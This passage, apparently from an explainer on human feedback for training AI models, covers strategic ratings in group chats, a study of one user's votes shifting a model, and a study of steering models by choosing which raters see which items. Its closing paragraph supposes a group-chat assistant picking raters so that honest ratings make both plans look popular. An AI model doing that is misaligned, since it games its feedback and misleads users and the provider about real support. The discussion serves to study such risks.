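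Repeated meetings could make people rate more or less strategically. Colleagues who notice that participant 4 gives a 1 to every plan they don't prefer may stop taking those ratings seriously, and concern for their reputation may deter participant 4. This deterrent works only if people can see who gave each rating. But repeated decisions also let people learn the rule, retaliate or trade favours, for example by supporting each other's preferred plans on alternate weeks. Kube and Puppe told their participants the results only at the end, so the experiment couldn't show such learning.

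The purpose of the feedback matters most. The five colleagues have an immediate reason to influence Friday's plan but little personal reason to influence a future model that millions of people will use, so most strategic ratings in a work chat would concern the current decision. These ratings become a training problem if the provider stores them and treats them as honest judgments of quality. A product could avoid much of this by asking separately which plan the group should adopt and whether the reply was accurate and useful. Participant 4 could then vote against A without calling it badly written.

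Some people want to change the model itself, and a small share of the feedback may be enough. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's votes can change how a model behaves for everyone.

#### Steering the result with honest feedback

Someone who chooses what each participant rates can make the result unfair even when everyone rates honestly. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who wants to influence a model without changing any answers. The organiser uses people's past judgments to predict who will rate which item highly, then assigns the items accordingly. Everyone does the same amount of work, every item gets the same number of ratings, and all the ratings are truthful.

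In one test, the team used 48 people's ratings of how dangerous road scenes looked in short videos, with three ratings for each training video. Assigning raters to videos so as to raise the trained model's scores increased them by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with assigning raters without looking at past judgments. Assignments meant to lower the scores reduced them by 3.5 points. The share of videos that the model marked as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9 in the second.

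Effects on judgments of chatbot safety varied much more. The share of replies that the model marked as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and by 5 in another. The team selected from existing ratings, so it didn't test how people would respond to a live organiser.

An assistant in a group chat could create the same problem if it chose whom to ask for feedback. Suppose it learns that participant 1 usually likes bold plans and participant 4 usually likes cautious ones. It could ask participant 1 about plan A and participant 4 about plan B, collect two honest high ratings, and report that both plans were popular. Training an assistant to get high ratings would encourage this. For the video ratings, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by making some assignments with a rule that didn't use past judgments. With only five people, the assistant can ask everyone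 about every plan.
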